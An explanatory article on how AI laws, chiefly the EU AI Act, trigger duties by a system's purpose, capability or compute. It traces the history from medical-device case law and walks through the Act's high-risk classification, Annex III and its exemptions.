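# Purpose-based triggers in AI rules and their fit with general-purpose systems

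## What is a purpose-based trigger?

In law, a trigger is the fact that makes a duty apply. For example, driving on a public road triggers the duty to hold a licence. A rule on artificial intelligence (AI) has a purpose-based trigger if it applies because of what a system is for, or what someone will do with its output, regardless of the software's capability. Lawmakers have often used such triggers. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a program that sorts job applications is subject to heavy duties, while a program that sorts holiday photos with much the same technology is subject to hardly any.

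Purpose-based triggers suit software that does one job, but many widely used AI products do hundreds. The same chat assistant drafts letters, explains tax forms and compares job candidates, and the company that sells it may never learn which of these a customer wanted it for. The EU, China and several US states have rules that depend on purpose, so their regulators have to deal with products whose use people decide after the sale.

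"Purpose-based trigger" is a term analysts use. Statutes use other wording, such as "intended purpose", "used in relation to" or "with the intent to". These phrases refer to different facts, and often to different people, though they are easy to read as meaning the same thing.

### Five things that laws call purpose

The best-known sense is the use that a product's maker intends. The AI Act calls this the "intended purpose". The definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a current copy of the Act's definitions, ties it to the instructions for use, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation. A company that advertises a program for sorting CVs gives it a recruitment purpose, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use, the category with the heaviest duties short of a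 ban. The engineers' private hopes for the program don't count and, on the face of the definition, neither does what customers go on to do with it.

Other rules start from what the user does. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code in force since January 2026, requires whoever provides care to tell the patient if an AI system "is used in relation to health care service or treatment". The duty applies whatever purpose the software was marketed for. A clinic owes the disclosure when it uses a general assistant to plan a patient's treatment, but not when it uses the same assistant to plan a staff party.

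A law can also attach duties to the kind of service on offer. California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, covers operators of "companion chatbots". The definition, as reproduced by the law firm ZwillGen, covers a system with a natural-language interface that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It doesn't depend on what a particular user wanted from a particular chat. But because the definition includes the words "capable of", a general assistant that can keep up a warm conversation for weeks may fit it, whatever its maker sells it for. A trigger that seems to be based on function can therefore become closer to one based on capability.

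A trigger can also depend on the purpose for which someone publishes an output. Since August 2026, people in the EU have had a right to know when they are reading AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. A generated paragraph about a town's drinking water may need a label on a news site but not in a private email, even when the software and text are identical.

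The last is a person's intent to bring about a result, which is easy to confuse with intended purpose. Intended purpose describes a product, and an official can find it in a brochure, whereas intent is a state of mind that somebody has to prove. The Texas chapter bans developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", and a disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group) is not enough by itself to prove that intent. A hiring tool would therefore not break the rule merely because it rejected older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones. Nor is a developer liable merely because somebody else put its system to a prohibited use.

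These senses can appear together in one short law. In the same Texas chapter, a government agency's duty to disclose covers systems "intended to interact with consumers", the clinic's duty depends on use, and the ban on discrimination depends on intent. So the word "purpose" is hard to interpret without knowing whose purpose it is and what would count as proof of it.

### Capability, compute and company size

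The main alternative is a capability-based trigger, which depends on what a model can do or on a proxy for that. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The AI Act uses both approaches. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the strictest tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

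A compute trigger avoids most of the difficulties of determining a system's purpose. Only the developer needs to measure the training compute, and it can do so before it has any customers. Nothing a customer later asks the model to do will change the result. But training compute does not measure what is at stake for anyone. A compute trigger can cover a huge model that only writes limericks and miss a small model, trained with a tiny fraction of the compute, that rejects job applicants.

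Company size works differently again, since it is a fact about the business and can be found in its accounts. In 2026 EU lawmakers added definitions of small and mid-sized firms to the AI Act. Under the Act, a firm's size mostly lightens duties that something else has triggered, for instance by allowing simpler technical documentation. The European Commission expected its proposal to make compliance easier for a further 8,250 companies. US state laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, use size to decide which companies have duties.

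### Models, systems, agents, and the people responsible for them

All these rules presuppose some vocabulary, and ChatGPT can illustrate the whole of it.

A *model* is the trained core that turns an input into an output. An ordinary user can't do much with it until somebody adds other parts, such as a screen to type into. According to the AI Act's preamble, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model is an essential component of an AI system but is not a system by itself. ChatGPT, the website and app through which people use OpenAI's GPT models, is a *system*. The GPT models are general-purpose AI models because they can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. ChatGPT inherits that range, so it is a general-purpose AI system.

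The *provider* is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of both the GPT models and ChatGPT. If a software company builds a GPT model into a recruitment product and sells that product under its own brand, the company is the provider of the product, and OpenAI remains the provider of the model.

The *deployer* is whoever uses a system under its own authority in the course of work. An insurer that gives its staff ChatGPT accounts is a deployer, but someone who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe at home is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. The everyday word "user" doesn't distinguish the insurer from the person at home, or from the employee at the keyboard.

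An *AI agent* is a system that plans and takes actions with tools towards a goal, under limited human supervision. ChatGPT acts as one when it can open a mailbox, search a database and send invitations without a person approving each step. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in its published FAQ that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude chose the steps itself. It found suppliers and adjusted the inventory, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

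### One employer, 200 applicants

Suppose an employer buys a general chat assistant for all its office staff. The vendor sells it for writing and research. When the employer receives 200 applications for a job, a personnel officer uploads the CVs and the job description, asks the assistant to rank the candidates, and invites the top ten to interview. The other 190 hear nothing more. No one has written any code or changed any settings.

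The table applies each kind of trigger to this one act. It leaves aside the exceptions and definitions of any particular law, and it assumes that a rule about uses would list hiring.

| Kind of trigger | Does ranking the applicants set it off? | Whose conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| Use the provider intends | Only if the provider's documents cover such a use, openly or by their breadth | The provider |
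| Use the deployer makes | Yes, from the moment the officer asks for a ranking | The employer |
| Function of the service | No. The assistant might count as, say, a companion chatbot on other grounds | Whoever offers the service |
| Purpose of a published output | No, since the ranking stays inside the firm | Whoever publishes |
| Intent to cause a result | Only if someone meant to discriminate unlawfully | The person with that intent |
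| Capability or compute | No. The model is over the line or under it before any CV arrives | The model's provider |
| Company size | No. Size is the same whatever the assistant does | The company that would owe the duty |

Only a trigger based on the deployer's use is clearly met. But the employer knows least about how the assistant works and how it might go wrong, which weakens the case for using this trigger everywhere. The provider knows far more about the assistant but nothing about these 200 people.

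### Fixing a purpose at a known moment

A purpose-based trigger requires someone to set the system's purpose at a time a regulator can identify. A seller of dedicated CV-sorting software does this in the normal course of business. The seller decides what to build, writes the instructions, markets the product to personnel departments and, before the first sale, carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements.

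Under the Act, misuse, performance and later changes are also measured against the purpose that the seller set, so they cannot be measured without one. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as predictable use that departs from the intended purpose, and "performance" as a system's ability to achieve that purpose. A later change can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment, if it alters the purpose that the provider assessed.

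*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that general-purpose systems lack the "anchoring reference point" that an initial assessment would supply. The users of a general chat assistant instead supply its purpose as they go along. In one afternoon, a personnel officer might have the assistant remove duplicate applications, arrange interview times and rank the candidates. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reads the Commission's draft as allowing the first two tasks to stay outside the high-risk category, while ranking will typically fall inside it. On that reading, the assistant would typically become high-risk from one request to the next, while a colleague in marketing might be using the same subscription to write slogans.

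Some uses are hard to classify even when everyone agrees on the facts. Schnurr describes personnel staff who rank candidates by hand but have an AI assistant summarise CVs or set out skills and degrees side by side. It is unclear whether that is close enough to hiring to count. The same doubt arises in education when a teacher has an assistant write sample solutions and then grades students' answers against them.

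It is also uncertain whose purpose should count when the vendor wrote the sales material, the employer bought accounts for everyone, and the officer typed the request. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, criticises the Act for leaving open whether the relevant intention belongs to the provider, the deployer or a third party, and whether anyone has to state it in advance. The first criticism is too strong, because Article 3(12) names the provider, but the one about timing is better. A definition that relies on the provider's documents works well when they describe a particular use, and much less well when they advertise help with almost anything.

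One solution is to apply the rules to everyone based on the purpose the provider intended at the time of sale. This gives a clear date and a single responsible party, but it also encourages the provider to disclaim every sensitive use in the small print. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are meant to prevent this, a disclaimer alone will not help a provider whose wider marketing promotes those uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

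The other way is to apply the rules according to how a system is used. The AI Act already does this in part. Under *Recital 84* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a deployer that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr worries that a low threshold for this would turn a great many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems, with obligations written for software companies. CERRE's corporate members, including Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they have an interest in where the threshold is set. The worry still seems sound for the employer with 200 CVs, which could not document how someone else's model was trained.

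Both approaches assume that a person chose the use at some point, but this assumption can fail with agents. Schnurr gives the example of an assistant that can plan and use tools and is connected to an organisation's internal systems. While pursuing a broader goal, it starts doing work the Act treats as high-risk, although nobody bought it for that work or requested it.

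## Why did AI rules start from purpose?

The AI Act's focus on purpose comes from EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer must meet the relevant requirements before selling a product. Nobody has used the product yet, so the manufacturer has to work out which requirements are relevant from what the product is for. The conference paper *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that engineers bury to drain or reinforce the ground. Manufacturers follow one European standard for fabric made for roads and another for fabric made for dams.

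Purpose is also the standard for judging quality. EU rules on diagnostic tests measure performance against it, as does the AI Act. Boine and Rolnick add a French case in which a court cancelled the sale of a pony because it stood two centimetres taller than advertised. The extra height would hardly matter for most ponies, but the seller had sold this one for competitions, and it was too tall to enter them.

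The AI Act's definition of intended purpose closely resembles the one in the European Union's 1993 directive on medical devices. That directive, since replaced by a regulation, covered a product only if its manufacturer intended it for certain medical uses, as shown by the manufacturer's label, instructions and promotional material. Products covered by the directive had to carry the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU safety requirements. In two disputes over the mark, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had to decide how much weight to give a manufacturer's own description of its product.

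### Brain Products and Snitem

BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold cognitive science researchers a system called ActiveTwo that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. BioSemi stated on its website that ActiveTwo was not for diagnosing or treating disease. Brain Products, a competitor whose similar equipment had the CE mark as a medical device, sued in Germany. It argued that ActiveTwo could be used for diagnosis and so needed certification, whatever BioSemi wrote in its marketing.

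The German court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled in 2012. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), a law firm's account of the judgment, the judges held that a product need not be certified as a medical device if its manufacturer did not conceive it for medical purposes. They pointed out that the directive refers throughout to patients, whereas ActiveTwo was used on healthy volunteers. The manufacturer's stated purpose therefore counted for more than what the device could do. Covington noted that this leaves a gap if a manufacturer disclaims medical use and then sells the product to a hospital for that use. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had suggested that a product whose very nature is solely medical is a medical device even if the manufacturer does not describe it as one, but the judges did not address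 this.

When the Brain Products case came back to Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof ruled for BioSemi in *Messgerät II* (2013) but set conditions. A manufacturer may restrict a dual-use product to non-medical use if the intended audience will clearly understand the restriction and the restriction is not arbitrary. BioSemi met both conditions. It addressed scientists who know electrophysiology, and its ActiveTwo system could not diagnose anything as sold, because a buyer would have had to install a conversion program and add other companies' diagnostic software. These facts limit how far the case supports a disclaimer on an AI product. A general chat assistant is on sale to everybody, and it will rank job applicants without any conversion.

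The Snitem case arose from a French rule requiring software that helps doctors prescribe drugs to pass a national certification procedure. Philips France sold such a program for intensive care and anaesthesia, and the program already had the CE mark. Philips and Snitem, the industry's trade association, argued that France could not require a second certification for a medical device that EU law already allowed onto the market. This argument worked only if the program was a medical device.

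The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, held that software is a medical device only if its manufacturer defines a specifically medical purpose for it. Use in a medical setting is not enough. The judges then looked at what the software did. A program that checks a particular patient's data against the drugs a doctor is considering, and warns of interactions or excessive doses, has a medical purpose, but one that only stores and transmits records does not, even in a hospital. If one product contains both, only the modules that qualify need the CE mark, and the manufacturer must identify their boundaries.

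*When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device* (Minssen, Mimler and Mak) concludes that the manufacturer's intended purpose remains the most important factor. That is the test the judges stated, but they applied it by looking at what the program did, not at what Philips had written about it. They also assessed the software module by module. This works for a prescription program whose dose checker is a separate piece of code, but a chat assistant has no separate CV-ranking module that could carry a CE mark.

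In both cases, the Court relied on a 2007 amendment to the directive, whose preamble excludes general-purpose software even when a hospital uses it. So EU law was already excluding such software years before the AI Act, and this did little harm when the software was a word processor.

A July 2026 ruling, Diagramm Halbach, has since made the manufacturer's stated purpose less decisive. The case concerned blank patient wristbands whose manufacturer had advertised them with statistics on medication errors. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the Court of Justice now requires both a stated medical use and an objective ability to serve one. The wristbands met neither requirement, since they did nothing that a name badge could not do. The law firm adds that a manufacturer cannot take a real medical device out of the rules by deleting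 the medical language. Sidley, another law firm, considers the ruling useful guidance for borderline software and AI tools. However, the ruling interprets the medical devices regulation, and no court has yet said whether the AI Act's similar definition includes the same objective requirement.

### From one job to a list of uses

The approach suits a product with one job, because its manufacturer settles the purpose before design and testing begin. The purpose also limits testing. Under the AI Act as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, tests did not need to go beyond what the intended purpose required. The manufacturer of a CV sorter would have to check it for bias against protected groups, but would not have to test it on holiday photos. The required accuracy also depended on the purpose, so software that handles asylum claims would need to be right more often than software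 that recognises songs.

The Commission had settled on this approach in a White Paper of February 2020, in which it judged risk by sector and intended use. The 2021 proposal turned this into a list of high-risk purposes, such as screening job applications, scoring creditworthiness, marking students and dispatching ambulances. The proposal's legal basis was the EU's power over the internal market, the usual basis for product rules.

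Boine and Rolnick trace the choice partly to what people meant by AI at the time. The best-known example in policy debates was COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. It put a few facts, such as age and number of prior arrests, into a statistical formula. Software like that has one purpose, and the harm it does depends heavily on where people use it. The Commission's definition of AI moved in the same direction. In 2018 it described systems that take actions with some autonomy to achieve goals. By 2021 it covered software that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives".

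But OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model built for no particular use, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Boine raised the problem of general AI in a French law journal in 2022, and she and Rolnick describe academics and interest groups pressing lawmakers on it soon after the Council's debates began.

Boine and Rolnick's 2023 paper shows that such a system escaped the high-risk list, and that its provider could not have complied even if it had wanted to. The proposal required training data with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intended the system to be used, and GPT-3's provider did not know who those people were. A town hall or school that put the system to a listed use would probably break the rules, because it lacked the training data and staff to bring the system up to standard. Boine and Rolnick expected users to ignore the law, keep general-purpose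 systems out of sensitive work, or pay to adapt them, which they thought local authorities were unlikely to manage.

They also objected that a list of sensitive uses misses harm that arises elsewhere. ChatGPT falsely accused a US radio host of embezzlement, for example, though nobody had deployed it for a listed use. This seems to me the stronger half of their case, because better documentation would not fix it. Another of their examples is less convincing. Researchers took a drug-discovery model, reversed the setting that penalised toxicity, and got 40,000 possible chemical weapons. That model was built for one job, so the example shows that people can misuse a narrow tool, which is a different problem from having no set purpose.

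### The repairs, from 2021 to 2024

The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, worked on its version of the Act until November 2022, and Boine and Rolnick trace how its position changed across successive drafts. The November 2021 draft stated that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose, and that putting one on the market should not by itself trigger any duty. Whoever then used the system in a high-risk context would become its provider. This was close to the earlier approach to hospital software, but it moved the burden to the user. In the hiring example, the vendor of the chat assistant would have had no duties, and the employer would have had the provider's duties instead.

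In May 2022, under the French presidency, the Council reversed its position. Providers of general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk contexts would have to meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance and technical documentation. A provider could avoid these requirements by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. Because the list of such uses was short and specific, Boine and Rolnick expected providers to exclude them all.

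The Council agreed its final text in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text kept some high-risk duties for general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to specify later, after a consultation and an impact assessment, how they would apply.

In June 2023, the European Parliament took a different approach in its own version. It put duties on providers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Whatever the model would be used for, its provider would have to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, document the model for companies building on it and register it in an EU database. Boine and Rolnick thought this a clear improvement, with two weaknesses. The text required "appropriate levels" of predictability, which nobody knew how to achieve. It also relied on companies to report their own risks,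 so a company that reported fewer could reach the market sooner.

The Act that the EU published in July 2024 kept both approaches, in separate chapters. It retained the list of high-risk purposes for systems and added duties, triggered by capability, for the models inside them, whatever their eventual use. The Commission explains this in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025.

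### How the model rules work

A model enters this track if it counts as general-purpose, for which the Act requires "significant generality". Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission offered a yardstick in its July 2025 guidelines. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that it combines a condition on the kinds of output the model produces with a training compute figure of 10^23 floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers), ten times the figure in the draft. A model that only transcribes speech stays outside the track even if its training used more compute than that, because its range of tasks is narrow. So breadth of purpose still affects which models enter the capability track.

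Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to openly licensed models whose parameters and other details are public, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act's heavier tier covers models that pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's examples include help with building biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if more than 10^25 operations were used in total to train it, a hundred times the entrance yardstick. In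 early 2025 the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can be due before training ends, because developers plan their compute in advance. Once the model reaches the threshold, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

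Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider may contest it by using the model's capabilities to show that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria that include test results, the number of users and access to tools. It accepts that a smaller model may pose systemic risk through its reach or the software people build around it.

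A company that modifies somebody else's model may become a model provider too. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would need more than 10^25. An employer that fine-tuned a model on its old recruitment files would use far less.

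Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may still cover models they never release publicly. The Act's preamble makes an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but not for models with systemic risk.

### Where the two tracks stand in December 2026

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or add further thresholds, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament's October 2026 timeline of the Act lists no change to the threshold, but it mainly tracks dates of application, so this is weaker evidence than confirmation from the Commission would be.

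The July 2025 guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said that they will guide its enforcement. Orrick, in its comparison of the draft and final texts, *EU Commission* (2025), expected them to evolve with the technology. They have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

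The purpose-based rules came first but are taking effect later than the rules for general-purpose models. They depend on technical standards for how high-risk systems can comply, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The missing standards were one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. As a result, the high-risk rules for recruitment, which were in the 2021 proposal, will apply from 2 December 2027. For general-purpose models, the Commission has not requested standards and points providers to a code of practice, and a developer that released a new model in autumn 2025 had duties from the day of release.

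## How does the EU AI Act classify a system by its purpose?

The recruitment rules due in December 2027 apply only to systems that count as high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. A provider checks, in order, whether its product is an AI system, whether EU safety law already regulates the product or something it is part of, and whether its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. A system on that list may still qualify for one of four exemptions, unless it profiles people.

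The most detailed guide to these steps is the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from the association of privacy professionals, the guidelines were due on 2 February, and the delay helped speed up the law that postponed the high-risk rules. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have come out by early December 2026. Although the draft isn't binding, Secure Privacy expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to start from it. The draft is out of date in two places because EU lawmakers amended the Act in July.

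### Is it an AI system, and what is it for?

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission warns that not all automated decision-making software meets this definition. A spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by adding up points for each qualification, using weights that a personnel officer typed in, would probably fall outside it because a person supplied the whole rule. A listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants, is therefore not enough by itself to make software high-risk.

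Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", so the same function can be on the high-risk list in one setting but not in another. The Commission therefore wants providers to state clearly what their systems do and where people should use them.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines separately, does not change a system's intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a program for scheduling interviews, and some recruiters predictably treat a slow reply as a sign that the candidate isn't interested. That misuse doesn't turn the program into a tool for evaluating candidates. A provider has to address foreseeable misuse in its risk management if the system is high-risk on other grounds. The line between use and misuse is harder to draw for a system marketed for almost anything, because the Commission would count some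 of its foreseeable uses as intended.

The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of the national authorities.

### Regulated products and their safety components

Article 6(1) mostly covers physical products. The European Commission explains that it applies when two conditions are both met. First, the AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body helps check that it meets the law. The Annex I laws cover products including toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

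The AI Act builds on decisions that lawmakers have already made about each kind of product. They generally require an outside check where a product is complex or its risks are high. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip this check if it follows official standards, but the Commission holds that doing so does not change the high-risk classification. The same point appears in the preamble to the 2025 toy safety regulation.

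Until July 2026 the Act defined a "safety component" as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of people or property. Lawmakers decided that this definition was too unclear and could cover systems that posed little risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of 8 July, therefore tied the first half of the definition to purpose. A component now has a safety function only if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. According to the law's preamble, the provider determines that purpose. The Commission's May draft quotes the older definition but interprets "safety function" much as the new law does.

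Under this definition, an AI system that predicts runaway pressure in a boiler and shuts the boiler down has a safety function, but one that recommends songs in a connected toy does not.

Under the new wording, the provider's purpose decides only half of the definition of a safety component, because the half about failure remains. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system used solely for things like convenience, performance or service efficiency is not a safety component, but under Article 6(1b) it becomes one if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance. The provider intends it to save energy, which is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's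 habits is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill.

The two halves of the definition also need different evidence. To identify a safety function, an official would read the instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. To assess the risk of failure, the official would examine how the system works and how it can break down, which the provider has less control over. In the Diagramm Halbach case on medical devices, the Court of Justice required both a stated purpose and an objective ability to serve it. Under the AI Act, meeting either half of the definition is enough, so a provider can't take a dangerous component out of the rules by describing it differently.

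The Commission limits the failure test to dangers that are more than theoretical and that threaten physical or mental harm to people or damage to property. Financial loss and reputational damage don't count, but psychological trauma that seriously affects someone's daily life does. The Commission's other examples include a lift's door-closing system and a car's lane assistance, both of which a provider might describe as conveniences.

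Two further changes in July narrowed the product rules. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of risks that don't affect health and safety, such as radio interference, that assessment no longer makes its AI components high-risk. The European Union also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly. A vision system that stops an industrial robot when a worker comes too close can still be high-risk, but the matching requirements for its manufacturer will be in the machinery rules, which the Commission must amend by August 2028.

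### The eight areas of Annex III

Recruitment software is classified under Article 6(2) because it is not a product such as a lift or a toy. That article makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III. The European Commission describes the annex as eight broad areas, each with a short list of uses.

| Area | Uses on the list, in brief |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
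| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning, assessing a suitable level of education, detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment | Recruiting and selecting people, deciding on terms, promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks by personal traits, monitoring staff |
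| Essential private and public services and benefits | Checking eligibility for benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, handling emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Predicting who may become a victim or reoffend, polygraphs, assessing evidence, profiling in investigations |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Polygraphs, assessing the risk a person poses, examining applications, identifying people |
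| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges, influencing elections or referendums |

A system can belong to one of these areas without being high-risk, because only the listed uses count. The Commission's draft excludes a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements, and one that places advertisements promoting a company as an employer, provided they aren't tied to a vacancy. A system that evaluates people's creditworthiness is on the list, but one that evaluates only companies isn't. When an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, it is acting for itself and not for the police, so its system isn't on the law enforcement list.

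The Act can classify similar technology differently depending on its purpose. A program that ranks candidates for a recruiter by comparing their CVs with a vacancy is high-risk, but one that a candidate uses to find the vacancies that best match their CV is not, because the employer doesn't control it and only the candidate receives the recommendations. The Commission considers an employment agency's system high-risk if it suggests vacancies to jobseekers and also ranks the jobseekers for employers, because the agency's staff use its output to decide whom to refer.

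A use on the high-risk list can still be unlawful, because Article 5 bans some uses of AI and its bans take precedence over the high-risk rules. The Act generally prohibits systems that infer emotions in the workplace, for example, but classifies emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons as high-risk.

The Commission can add, change or remove uses on the high-risk list by delegated act, subject to conditions, and it must review the list every year. A new kind of use that affects people as seriously as the listed ones stays outside the high-risk category until the Commission adds it.

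### Why human review does not change the class

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether a system's intended purpose includes a listed use. Vendors of decision tools often point out that a person makes the final decision, but the European Commission reasons that having a person check the output changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people will use it. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight removed a system from the category, a provider could escape the other requirements by meeting this one.

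The Commission classifies as high-risk a job-matching tool whose output includes a list of the top five candidates. Recruiters can review the ranking, override it or add to it, but it is still a primary input for their decision, and a low position could keep a disabled candidate from getting the job. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a system that labels applicants "high risk" after a background check, because recruiters with many applications may reject those candidates without opening their files.

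This seems right for hiring, where a recruiter facing hundreds of CVs has little reason to read the ones at the bottom of the ranking. But a vendor gets no lighter class for designing a tool that makes recruiters read every CV. Under paragraph 71, human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does a minor task, such as improving work a person has already finished. A provider can't get an exemption by adding a human approval requirement to the manual.

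### High-risk before anyone uses it

The phrase "intended to be used" appears throughout Annex III, except for remote biometric identification and emergency calls. Paragraph 77 of the draft equates the phrase with the provider's intended purpose, and paragraph 78 adds that a system can be high-risk even if nobody is using it. For example, a CV ranker is high-risk even if the company that built it never finds a customer. The provider must assess the intended use before putting the system on the EU market, and a high-risk system must meet the requirements by then.

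This timing suits requirements that a company can meet only in advance. If a company improves its training data after employers have begun rejecting people, the change comes too late for those applicants.

The European Commission holds that a system can't be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its intended purpose does not include a listed use, even if somebody is using it for one, such as ranking job applicants. In that case, Article 25 can pass the provider's duties to whoever changed the purpose.

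### The four exemptions

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3). The legislators' reasoning was that some systems play too small a part in a decision to affect its outcome materially. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** It might convert scanned documents to text, put files into fixed folders or return incomplete forms. It loses the exemption if it labels material "useful" or "less useful", or gives it a score.
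- **It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.** It might flag contradictions in a finished report or link each conclusion to the evidence. If it proposes a substantially different result, it is no longer just improving the work.
- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** An example is software that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the teacher's assessment unless a person reviews the matter properly.
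- **It does preparatory work for an assessment.** It might give a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and guidance, but it must not recommend what to do about a particular claimant.

The European Commission wants authorities to interpret these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also states that nobody has to separately assess whether the system is risky. A system that meets one condition can be exempt even if some risk remains.

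That is hard to reconcile with the same paragraph's statement that the conditions must be read in light of the requirement that a system should not materially influence the decision. Finding duplicates is a narrow procedural task, but a program that mistakes two applicants with the same name for one person, and deletes one of them, has decided the outcome for that applicant. The Commission's example of a visa office suggests where it would set the limit, since the program there may mark exact duplicates but must not filter out or hide documents.

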